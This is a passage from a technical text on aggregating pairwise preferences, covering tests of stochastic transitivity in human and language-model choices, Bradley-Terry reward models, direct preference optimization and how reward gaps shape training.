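Noothigattu and colleagues see the failure of majority consistency as a trade-off, in which the fit preserves a strong preference in one pair by going against a weak majority in another. In the 51% example, everyone prefers B to C, while A's majorities are narrow. Halpern and colleagues describe the win-rate order as favouring broad acceptability, because it places compromises to which no group strongly objects high and polarising answers low. They also report the classic criticism that it favours bland answers.

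"Strong" here refers to the share of people who agree, not to how much they care, so a preference for B over C can be strong even if everyone prefers B only slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that weighing how much people care, by maximising average utility, also has dangers, because it can let the people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

Another objection is that the rule rewards strategic answers. In the colour example, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6. If two of the three blue supporters falsely claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins. Monotonicity guarantees that an honest vote for blue over red can't hurt blue, but it doesn't prevent people from helping blue by lying about red and green.

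Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that every deterministic rule for choosing among three or more possible winners, not just win rates, is open to strategic answers unless one person always decides. Rules that use chance can avoid this problem. The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly drawn person. Someone who judges a few pairs out of many thousands has little influence and may not know which lie would help. The danger is greater when a large group coordinates its answers.

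When everyone must share one answer, the compromise seems at least as defensible as the narrow majority's choice. The dependence on irrelevant items is a more serious flaw, since few people would accept that adding green should affect whether red ranks above blue.

### Serving groups separately

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. If half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second, any policy that treats all users the same satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that chooses the answer based on each user's type satisfies everyone.

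Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as students and nurses. Their method matches Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee within every group at once, using one comparison per user. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the model is free to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The researchers tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

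The developer has to specify the groups in advance, because isolated comparisons can't reveal them. If half the people rank three items B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every win probability is 1/2. The same is true if half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. But everyone ranks A second in the first population, while half the people rank it first and half rank it last in the other. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a general proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying such types requires rankings of at least three responses. Knowing how each person answered all three pairs would give the same information here.

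## Do real comparisons satisfy these models?

Real comparisons often violate SST, especially when some items are much more alike than others. Violations of weak transitivity are rarer and harder to establish. A ranking by win rate can remain largely intact despite both kinds of violation, because a win rate averages over many opponents, but items close together in the order may swap places.

### Why noise alone produces violations

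Observed win rates can violate SST even when the underlying probabilities satisfy it. SST requires the best item in a triple to beat the worst with a probability at least as high as those for the other two pairs. Suppose the better item in every pair wins with probability 0.75. SST then holds, but only just, because all three probabilities are equal. With 80 comparisons per pair, the observed rates scatter around 0.75, and in nearly two thirds of triples the best item's rate against the worst is lower than at least one of the other two. More comparisons don't lower this share, since each of the three rates remains equally likely to be the highest.

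The violations do get smaller with more comparisons, though. We define a triple's deficit as the amount by which the best item's rate against the worst falls short of the larger of the other two rates, or zero if it doesn't fall short. In this example, noise alone produces an average deficit of about 0.041 with 80 comparisons per pair and 0.004 with 8,000. The average deficit is therefore more informative than the share of triples that violate SST, provided we know how much of it to expect from noise.

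Simulation can provide this benchmark. The analyst fits win probabilities that satisfy the assumption being tested, then simulates the experiment many times with the same number of comparisons. If only 1% of the simulations have an average deficit as large as the real one, noise is an unlikely explanation.

The same method works for counting cycles. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of the triples of films formed cycles, depending on the model. Coin flips would give 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles. Simulations from the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths gave 16.1% to 19.9%.

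The models' choices were more orderly than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. But the researchers used the setting that makes the models' output as repeatable as possible, and repeating a question gave the same answer 96% to 100% of the time on average. Most of the cycles would therefore recur if the researchers asked again, so they are probably real features of the choices. The Bradley-Terry simulations contain more cycles because they treat every close comparison as a coin toss.

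### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Davidson and Marschak noted in 1958 that people choose inconsistently even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. So when someone's choices form a cycle, an experimenter has to work out whether their preferences are cyclic or they made a mistake.

In 1969 Amos Tversky designed gambles to provoke real cycles. In one set of five, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chances will prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, because the prize is larger each time. But the difference in the chances between the first and the last is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose the last. Tversky reported such cycles, but researchers have argued ever since about how many reflect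 real preferences.

One way to tell whether a cycle reflects a person's preferences or only errors is to ask every question twice. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. The three answers form a cycle 9% of the time, but the same cycle appears in both rounds only 0.7% of the time. Someone with truly cyclic preferences and the same error rate would repeat the cycle 53% of the time.

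*Risky decision making* applied a model of this kind, called a true and error model, to gambles in which a cycle seemed likely. Gamble A pays $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05. Gamble B replaces the $14 with $12. Gamble C pays $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.10. A is better than B, and B is better than C, yet many undergraduates choose C over A. If they pick the better gamble in the two simpler comparisons, their choices form a cycle. The model indicated that very few participants, if any, had truly cyclic preferences. Participants also chose C over A much less often as the study went on, so their behaviour was changing as well as noisy.

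### Similar options

Evidence against SST is much stronger. He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review in which Mellers and colleagues report that weak and moderate transitivity usually hold, while SST is "frequently violated". Violations usually occur because similar items are easier to compare, as in the story of the bicycles and the pony.

He and Natenzon describe three experiments that show this pattern. In 1969 Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had the same area as each other. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. These errors can't reflect differences in taste, because the question has a right answer.

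Soltani, De Martino and Camerer gave 21 Caltech undergraduates a safe lottery and a risky one, adjusted so that each student chose the two about equally often. The students chose an improved version of the safe lottery over the original 95% of the time, but over the risky lottery only 78% of the time. They chose the original safe lottery over a worse version 96% of the time, but the risky lottery over that worse version only 67% of the time. Lea and Ryan found a similar pattern in female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls.

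The table shows these results together with the snack choices from an earlier section.

| Items, in order | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Bradley-Terry value for first over third | Win-rate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle, similar shape, different shape | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67, 0.38, 0.44 |
| Improved safe lottery, safe, risky | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.74, 0.35, 0.41 |
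| Risky lottery, safe, worse safe | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.56, 0.65, 0.29 |
| Frog calls B, A, C | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.61, 0.57, 0.32 |
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.44 |

The product rule overestimates the last rate in every row, by 17 to 29 percentage points. The effect on the order varies. The frogs' calls keep the order given by the majorities. In the snack data, a majority prefers M&M's to fruit snacks, but fruit snacks have the higher win rate because M&M's lose so heavily to KitKat.

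The safe and risky lotteries tie, so which one scores higher depends on the third lottery. The risky one scores higher when the third is an improved version of the safe one, and lower when the third is a worse version. With all four lotteries in the collection, the risky one does better against the improved version and the safe one does better against the worse version, so neither row dominates the other.

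We can't tell from these examples how common such reversals are, because He and Natenzon chose theirs to illustrate violations, and the third lotteries were there to reveal the effect of similarity. But the conditions are ordinary. Any collection that contains several versions of the same item mixes easy comparisons with hard ones, and the same effect appears in Arena's votes among similar language models.

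### Seven language models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and every model compared all 1,225 pairs.

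Wording and presentation can create apparent violations, because mixing answers from different conditions is a form of pooling. The researchers therefore used four wordings of each question, showed every pair in both orders, and labelled the two options with random letters. They sorted the items by win rate and measured the average deficit over all triples. For the benchmark, they fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each win probability from the gap between the two items' win rates, then used the curve to simulate the data 1,000 times.

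They then repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The table gives the median excess of the observed deficit over the benchmark, in percentage points:

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
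| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | not listed |

The excess was positive in every condition and statistically significant at the 5% level, so neither wording nor presentation order can explain it. But with this much data, even an excess too small to matter in practice can be significant, such as Qwen 3.6's 0.02 points on cities. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, had the largest excess in all four tasks. The newer and larger Gemma model had a smaller excess than the older one in every task.

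Some individual violations are large. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a cycle, so it violates weak transitivity as well as SST.

The share of triples that violate SST is harder to interpret. For DeepSeek-R1 on cities, Chawla and colleagues report an average of 5.7% in one part of their paper and 42% in another. The two figures may come from different ways of counting violations, and noise can also produce a high share.

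### What the test can reject

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices if the noise is independent and identically distributed. Their benchmark is narrower than this conclusion suggests, because it assumes one curve for all pairs, whereas SST allows matrices that no single curve fits, such as the one for the four cars.

The benchmark doesn't even include every Bradley-Terry model, because it uses gaps in win rate instead of gaps in quality. Suppose ten items follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Two are far better than the rest, and one of the two beats the other 90% of the time. Their win-rate scores differ by only 0.08, because both almost always beat the remaining eight. Six of those eight are equally good, one is slightly better and one is slightly worse. The slightly better one beats the slightly worse one 70% of the time, but their scores differ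 by 0.17 because it also does better against the other six. The pair with the larger gap in scores has the lower win probability, so no non-decreasing curve fits both pairs.

This affects the test by changing how noisy the simulations are. Chance violations are largest where the true probabilities in a triple are nearly equal. If the fitted curve makes them too unequal, the simulated deficits will be too small, and the test may reject a matrix that satisfies SST. Chawla and colleagues justify using win rates with an approximation that holds when the qualities are close together. That condition is doubtful for cities ranging from New York to places a small fraction of its size.

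A test of SST itself would simulate from the SST matrix closest to the data. The larger excesses in the table and cycles like the one with the athlete would probably survive such a test, but the smallest excesses might not.

### One model, several orderings?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, like the pooled choices of people who disagree. They fit up to five Bradley-Terry models at once, each with its own qualities, share of the comparisons and rate of random answers.

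The effective number of components summarises a fit. It is 1 if a single component accounts for everything and 5 if all five have equal shares. People's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas gave three components with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, an effective number of 2.6. The largest is a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. The second is a preference for protecting doctors, executives and others of high status who obey the law, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 had a single component on this task, similar to the largest human one. DeepSeek-R1 had an effective number of 4.9, close to the maximum, so a fit with more components might have used them too.

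On factual questions, the components seem to reflect confusion more than differences in values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 ranked it 3rd in two components with a combined share of 41%, and 41st in the largest component.

The mixture doesn't account for all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit gave an effective number of 1.00, even though the test had rejected a single ordering in all eight. One of them is OLMo 3 on half-lives, which has one of the largest excesses in the table. Either the test rejected too readily, or these violations have another cause.

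Similarity between items is one possible cause of violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, which is how similar items produce violations in a single chooser. The fit also uses only the totals for each pair, and different populations can produce the same totals. The components therefore depend on assuming that each is a Bradley-Terry model with random answers.

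As a more direct check, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine and little or no gain on cities and jokes. Five of the seven models had more than one component on jokes, so finding several components doesn't guarantee better predictions.

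### Weaker conditions, fewer violations

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found far fewer violations because they tested less demanding conditions. They asked ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to choose between pairs of gambles drawn from five sets of five, including three sets from Tversky. They wrote the gambles in six ways, presented each pair in both orders and used ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices in total.

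Song and colleagues tested weak transitivity and a mixture model in which every choice follows some strict ranking, drawn at random each time. With five options, the mixture model is equivalent to requiring

M_AB + M_BC − M_AC ≤ 1

for every three options. Neither condition implies the other: the essay readers' cycle satisfies only the mixture model, and rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfy only weak transitivity. All five triples in the table of similar options satisfy both conditions, although they violate SST.

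For each condition, Song and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the matrices that satisfy the condition with how well they fit all possible matrices. A value above 3.16 is substantial evidence for the condition, a value below 0.316 is substantial evidence against it, and values in between are inconclusive. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against a condition, and all 11 came from versions of Llama that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instruction following.

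This design can't give very strong evidence for weak transitivity. Five options form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 patterns of favourites, and 120 of these contain no cycle. If all win probabilities are equally likely in advance, weak transitivity has a prior probability of about 12%. Data can raise this to 100% at most, so the Bayes factor can't exceed about 8.5.

Combining the two presentation orders also makes violations harder to find. If a model always picks the first gamble, every observed rate is exactly 1/2, so the model would never count as intransitive even though it isn't comparing the gambles. In one of the Tversky sets, as Song and colleagues list it, three of the ten pairs also contain a gamble that is at least as good as the other in both prize and chance, which makes a cycle less likely.

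The two studies of language models are compatible because choices can violate SST by several percentage points on average and still mostly satisfy weak transitivity, as in the human data.

### Models that allow cycles

A model can allow cycles by giving each item two numbers, a_i and b_i, and setting the log-odds of i against j to

a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

If b is 1 for every item, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if we treat the two numbers as coordinates and space rock, scissors and paper evenly around a circle centred on the origin, the formula gives the same positive log-odds for rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock. More numbers per item allow more complicated patterns.

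Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, generalise this idea. They allow any matrix of log-odds in which swapping the two items in a pair flips the sign, but limit the sum of its singular values. This limit favours matrices made of a few strong patterns without fixing the number of patterns in advance. The best fit is easy to compute because any locally best solution is also the best overall.

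The extra freedom makes the win probabilities harder to estimate. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair and a fixed limit on complexity, their mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, compared with 1/n for the Bradley-Terry model. Lee and Chen prove that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate in the worst case. However, singular value thresholding guarantees the same rate under SST, so dropping SST need not make the guarantee worse than that of this fast method.

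They report better predictions than the Bradley-Terry model in settings with many violations, such as the computer game StarCraft II. Players choose between combat units with different strengths, so strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. Where transitivity largely holds, as in professional tennis, they claim only that their method is robust.

In their best predictive model for StarCraft II, more than 70% of the triples violate SST, close to the 75% we would expect if we drew every win probability at random. But this figure counts tiny violations along with large ones, and nothing in the method pushes small estimation errors back towards SST. The improved predictions are better evidence that the cycles matter.

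Allowing cycles doesn't always improve predictions. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied language models that score answers from 1 to 9 and give a probability for each score. One way to compare two answers is by their mean scores, which can never produce a cycle. Another is to prefer the answer more likely to get the higher score, and this rule can produce cycles, as with the three dice from an earlier section. They tested both rules with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of human judgments. When the models gave scores without written reasoning, the two rules' accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

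A model with cycles also doesn't determine an overall ranking of the items, as Lee and Chen point out about their own model. They define an item's score as its average strength within a chosen group, which is the win-rate score when the group is the whole collection. An analyst who gives up SST to get better predictions may therefore end up ranking items by the same rule as before.

### When a violation changes the order

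A majority winner falls behind in win rate only when worse results against other opponents outweigh its direct advantage. M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, which puts them 0.16 ahead in total score. But they did 0.23 worse than fruit snacks against KitKat, so they end up 0.07 behind. Adding two more snacks against which M&M's did 4 percentage points better than fruit snacks would restore the majority order.

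In a large collection, the direct comparison between two items has little effect on which has the higher win rate. Suppose one of 50 items beats another 60% of the time. It still has the lower win rate if it does worse by an average of just over 0.4 percentage points against the other 48. Violations mostly cancel out when they favour one item against some opponents and the other item against the rest, but not when they all favour the same item, which near-copies can cause. In the rectangle experiment, adding more copies of the larger rectangle would widen the gap in win rate between the two rectangles of equal area, because the one similar in shape to the copies would lose heavily to each of them.

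Violations are less likely to change the order of items that are far apart. If one item beats another 90% of the time and does better against most opponents, a few violations won't reverse the order of their win rates. Wrong orderings are therefore mainly a risk among close competitors, but wrong probabilities are common throughout the ranking. The excess deficits that Chawla and colleagues found are large enough to reorder close items if they point in the same direction, but an average over triples doesn't show their direction. To count the reversals, an analyst would have to compare the majority order with the win-rate order for each pair.

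Jee and Shaw's film comparisons give some idea of how stable a fitted order is in practice. The rankings from five separate runs had average rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model. Asking which film the model "likes more" or which is "closer to its taste" changed the ranking little, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But when they asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.31 with the others. This change of question altered the order far more than repeating the experiment did, even though cycles were uncommon in the original choices.

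## Learning a reward model from human comparisons

So far the items have formed a fixed list, and people could compare any two of them many times. But a language model can always write a new response, so its developers fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). This number corresponds to the quality w_i. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the Bradley-Terry model as heavily used to fit reward models. The earlier results apply only in part, because the function can't give every response an arbitrary score, and because training often depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

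### From one choice to a gradient step

A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, the Bradley-Terry model gives this choice the probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. The reward-model loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The total loss over all comparisons is the negative log-likelihood, so the reward function that minimizes it is the maximum likelihood fit. To build the reward model, developers usually start from a copy of the language model and add a final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number.

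A toy reward model illustrates the effect of a single comparison. It uses two features of a response, the number of correct facts and the length in hundreds of words, with starting weights of 0.2 and 0.3. A rater prefers a short response with three correct facts to a long one with two.

| | facts | hundreds of words | reward before | reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
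| Rejected response | 2 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Another short response | 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Another long response | 1 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

Before the step, the gap between winner and loser is −0.4, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.401 and the loss is 0.913. Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate, times 1 − 0.401, times the winner's value for that feature minus the loser's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on facts rises by 0.060 to 0.260 and the weight on length falls by 0.120 to 0.180. The gap shrinks to −0.10, the probability rises to 0.475 and the loss falls to 0.745. The factor 1 − 0.401 measures how surprising the choice was. If the model had given the choice a probability of 0.95, the step would have been about one-twelfth as large.

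### One comparison per response

The step reversed the order of the last two responses in the table, though nobody compared them, because they share features with the pair that the rater judged. Reward models depend on this sharing. Sun and Shen note that a typical dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once. By contrast, in the Arena votes they cite, 130 language models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. If every response had its own free score, a dataset where each response appears once would have no finite fit, because every winner would be undefeated. Nothing would connect one pair to another, either. With shared features, every comparison helps to estimate the same weights. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, an approach that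 dates to Springall in 1973.

Sun and Shen extend the theory to neural networks. They prove that the predicted probabilities and reward gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows, provided that the Bradley-Terry model is true, the true reward is a smooth function of the features, and the network grows with the data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks as n^(−a/(a + d)), where d is the number of features and a is larger for smoother rewards and for data with fewer lopsided pairs. If a is 4 and there are 1,000 features, halving the bound takes 2²⁵¹ times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it can't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

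Sharing also spreads mistakes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) warn in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that preference data cover a limited part of the possible prompts and responses, and don't directly constrain the fitted model elsewhere.

### Clips of robots and random answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this loss to train software agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one. A clip's reward was the sum of the rewards at each moment, and the difference between the two clips' rewards determined the win probability. If a contractor judged the clips equally good, each received half a win. The researchers left out pairs that the contractor couldn't compare. Each answer took three to five seconds, and each experiment with real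 people required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice is then

0.05 + 0.9 σ(gap)

which never falls below 0.05. Suppose a contractor presses the wrong button when the gap is 6 in favour of the other clip. Under the ordinary loss, the factor that scales the gradient step is 0.998. With the allowance for random answers it is 0.043, so one slip in an obvious case hardly changes the reward.

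As an earlier section showed, random answers don't change the order of the win probabilities. But the new link function isn't logistic, so if the model were false, even a balanced fit with a free score for every clip might not rank the clips by win rate. Under SST, Pareto efficiency still guarantees that such a fit ranks them correctly.

Christiano and colleagues normalized the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the rewards' overall level. Their clips generally started from different situations, so comparisons could link rewards across situations and leave only a single constant, added to every reward, undetermined.

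### A free constant for every prompt

Raters of language models usually compare two responses to the same prompt. In these comparisons, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change any predicted probability. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't distinguish equivalent reward functions.

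A reward of 3 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem is therefore no evidence that the medical answer is better. For the same reason, a developer can't use a single cutoff, such as a reward of 2, to reject bad responses to all prompts. Shared features don't solve the problem. If the toy model had a third feature that described only the prompt, such as its length, the feature would be the same for both responses in every pair, so training would never change its weight.

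Developers can fix the constants by convention, for example by setting the average reward to zero for every prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the reward of one reference response makes the reward unique. For language models, this would require one reference response per prompt.

Sun and Shen propose comparisons across prompts, in which a rater judges a response to one prompt against a response to another. Such pairs tend to differ more in quality, so raters should make fewer mistakes. In their simulations, these comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar. But the simulated rater was a reward model. If its developers trained it only on comparisons within prompts, its scores contained the same arbitrary constants. It's also unclear what a person should look for when comparing a poem with a medical answer.

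### Direct preference optimization

In the last step of RLHF, the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started. If π_0 is the starting model and π the trained one, the quantity to maximise for each prompt is

average reward − β × average of log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x))

where both averages are over the trained model's own responses. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π can be any distribution over responses, the best choice is

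π(y|x) = π_0(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to every reward for one prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) equally, so it has no effect.

Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives direct preference optimization (DPO):

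loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_0(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_0(y_l|x)))

This loss replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Suppose raters prefer one response to another two times in three, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 2. At the optimum with β = 1, training doubles the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

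Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters and found that it matched or exceeded the response quality of ordinary RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. As in the toy example, each gradient step is proportional to how surprising the choice was. When they removed this factor, the language model could degenerate. The loss constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so training can make the preferred response less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

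### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Jean-François Ton question whether a reward model needs to predict win probabilities. They propose order consistency as the goal, which means the learned rewards only need to put the responses in the true order.

They assume that a rater answers correctly with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the true gap and ξ is an increasing function between 0.5 and 1. This assumption is weaker than the Bradley-Terry model in that ξ can have any increasing shape. But it is still a difference model, so it excludes the four cars as well as the similar items and cycles that experiments have found.

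If raters are more likely than not to prefer the better response in every pair, a reward model that agrees with them as often as possible orders the responses correctly. Suppose a rater prefers the better response in a pair with probability ξ. A model that orders the pair correctly agrees with the rater with probability ξ, while a model that orders it wrongly agrees with probability 1 − ξ, which is lower by 2ξ − 1. For example, if raters are right 70% of the time on every pair, no model can agree with more than 70% of new answers on average, and a model that agrees with 66% has 10% of the pairs in the wrong order.

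Sun and Shen's own bound is less useful. It assumes that the model agrees with a share 1 − δε of the raters' answers, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. If the raters are also right with probability at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²) on all but a share κ of the pairs, then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly. The first assumption alone requires more than 85% agreement, but reward models reached about 68% on helpfulness in the experiment on hidden context by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

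Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is loose. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the model must agree with 99% of the answers and the raters must be correct about 97% of the time, yet the bound guarantees that the model is right on only 60% of the pairs, minus κ. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the rater or the rater is wrong, which happens on at most about 4% of the pairs, plus κ.

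The paper's alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won without seeing its opponent. The reward is the log-odds of winning. With enough data, the predicted probability is the response's average chance of beating its opponents, so the classifier estimates a win-rate score from features. For the four summaries in the running example, the log-odds would be 0.92, 0.30, −0.30 and −0.92, which preserve the order but shrink the gaps between adjacent summaries from 0.69 to about 0.61. Like raw win rates, the classifier's scores will be too high for responses that tend to meet weaker opponents.

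Sun and Shen compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets and different amounts and qualities of labels. They used another reward model to simulate the rater, with error rates from 5% to 38%. To test a fitted reward model, they generated 500 responses to a prompt, picked the one with the highest fitted reward, and looked up its score from the simulated rater. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

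The simulated answers followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the classifiers' advantage can't come from a mismatch between that model and the data. It probably comes from how the methods handle limited, noisy data. The runs don't show how either method would perform with human raters, or in training that depends on the size of the rewards.

### Picking the best response

In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n responses and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Any reward function that orders the responses correctly leads to the same selection, whether the best response scores 0.01 or 100 higher than the next.

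But the order has to be right at the top, and ordering most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly except for one in 500, which are poor but receive the highest scores. More than 99% of random pairs are still in the right order. Yet a random set of 500 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one of these overrated responses, in which case best-of-500 returns a poor response. Formenti and colleagues make the same point about training, which can systematically favour the responses that a preference model overvalues.

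They look for such errors by fitting several preference models to the same data and training two language models to play a game. The first writes a response meant to keep the preference models in agreement, and the second writes an alternative meant to make them disagree. People could then judge these pairs to correct the preference models. In small experiments with a simulated rater, the method found more pairs that the preference models ranked in the wrong order. The method misses errors that all the preference models share. Christiano and colleagues had also used disagreement to choose which clips to show people, and found that this made results worse in some tasks.

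### When the gaps matter

The order of the responses is no longer enough when the developer wants to compare systems by their average reward. Suppose one system always gives the middle of three responses, and another gives the best or the worst with equal probability. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, both systems average 1. If they are 0, 1 and 10, the first still averages 1 and the second averages 5. The order is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to determine how the systems compare.

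Most training decisions involve averages of this kind, because a change that improves the answers to some prompts can worsen the answers to others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, and performance on some deteriorated throughout. The paper proves that no method limited to comparisons of responses can always select the most preferred language model from those available, because the comparisons don't show how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a loss on another.

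Raters' mistakes are the only evidence of the size of the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt. Raters who never made mistakes would give the same answers for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as for 0, 1 and 10. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) assumes unlimited comparisons without errors and examines how close they can get us to the best possible model. Noisy answers reveal the gaps only if we know the link function, which Sun and Shen's assumption doesn't specify, and if hidden context doesn't distort the answers.

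Training with a penalty turns these gaps directly into probabilities. The table applies the formula for the best π to a starting model that gives three responses equal probability:

| Rewards (worst, middle, best) | β | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 1 | 6.6% | 44.4% | 49.0% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 5 | 10.4% | 12.7% | 76.9% |

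The gaps between rewards can determine which response becomes the most common. If the starting model gives the worst, middle and best responses probabilities of 30%, 69% and 1%, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 raise the middle one to 83% and the best one to only 3%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 raise the best one to 99%.

Reward gaps also affect the speed of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the language model's current responses. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

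Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't necessarily help. A reward model may spread its scores widely over bad responses that the language model almost never generates, and barely separate the responses it does generate. For the same reason, a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for training another.

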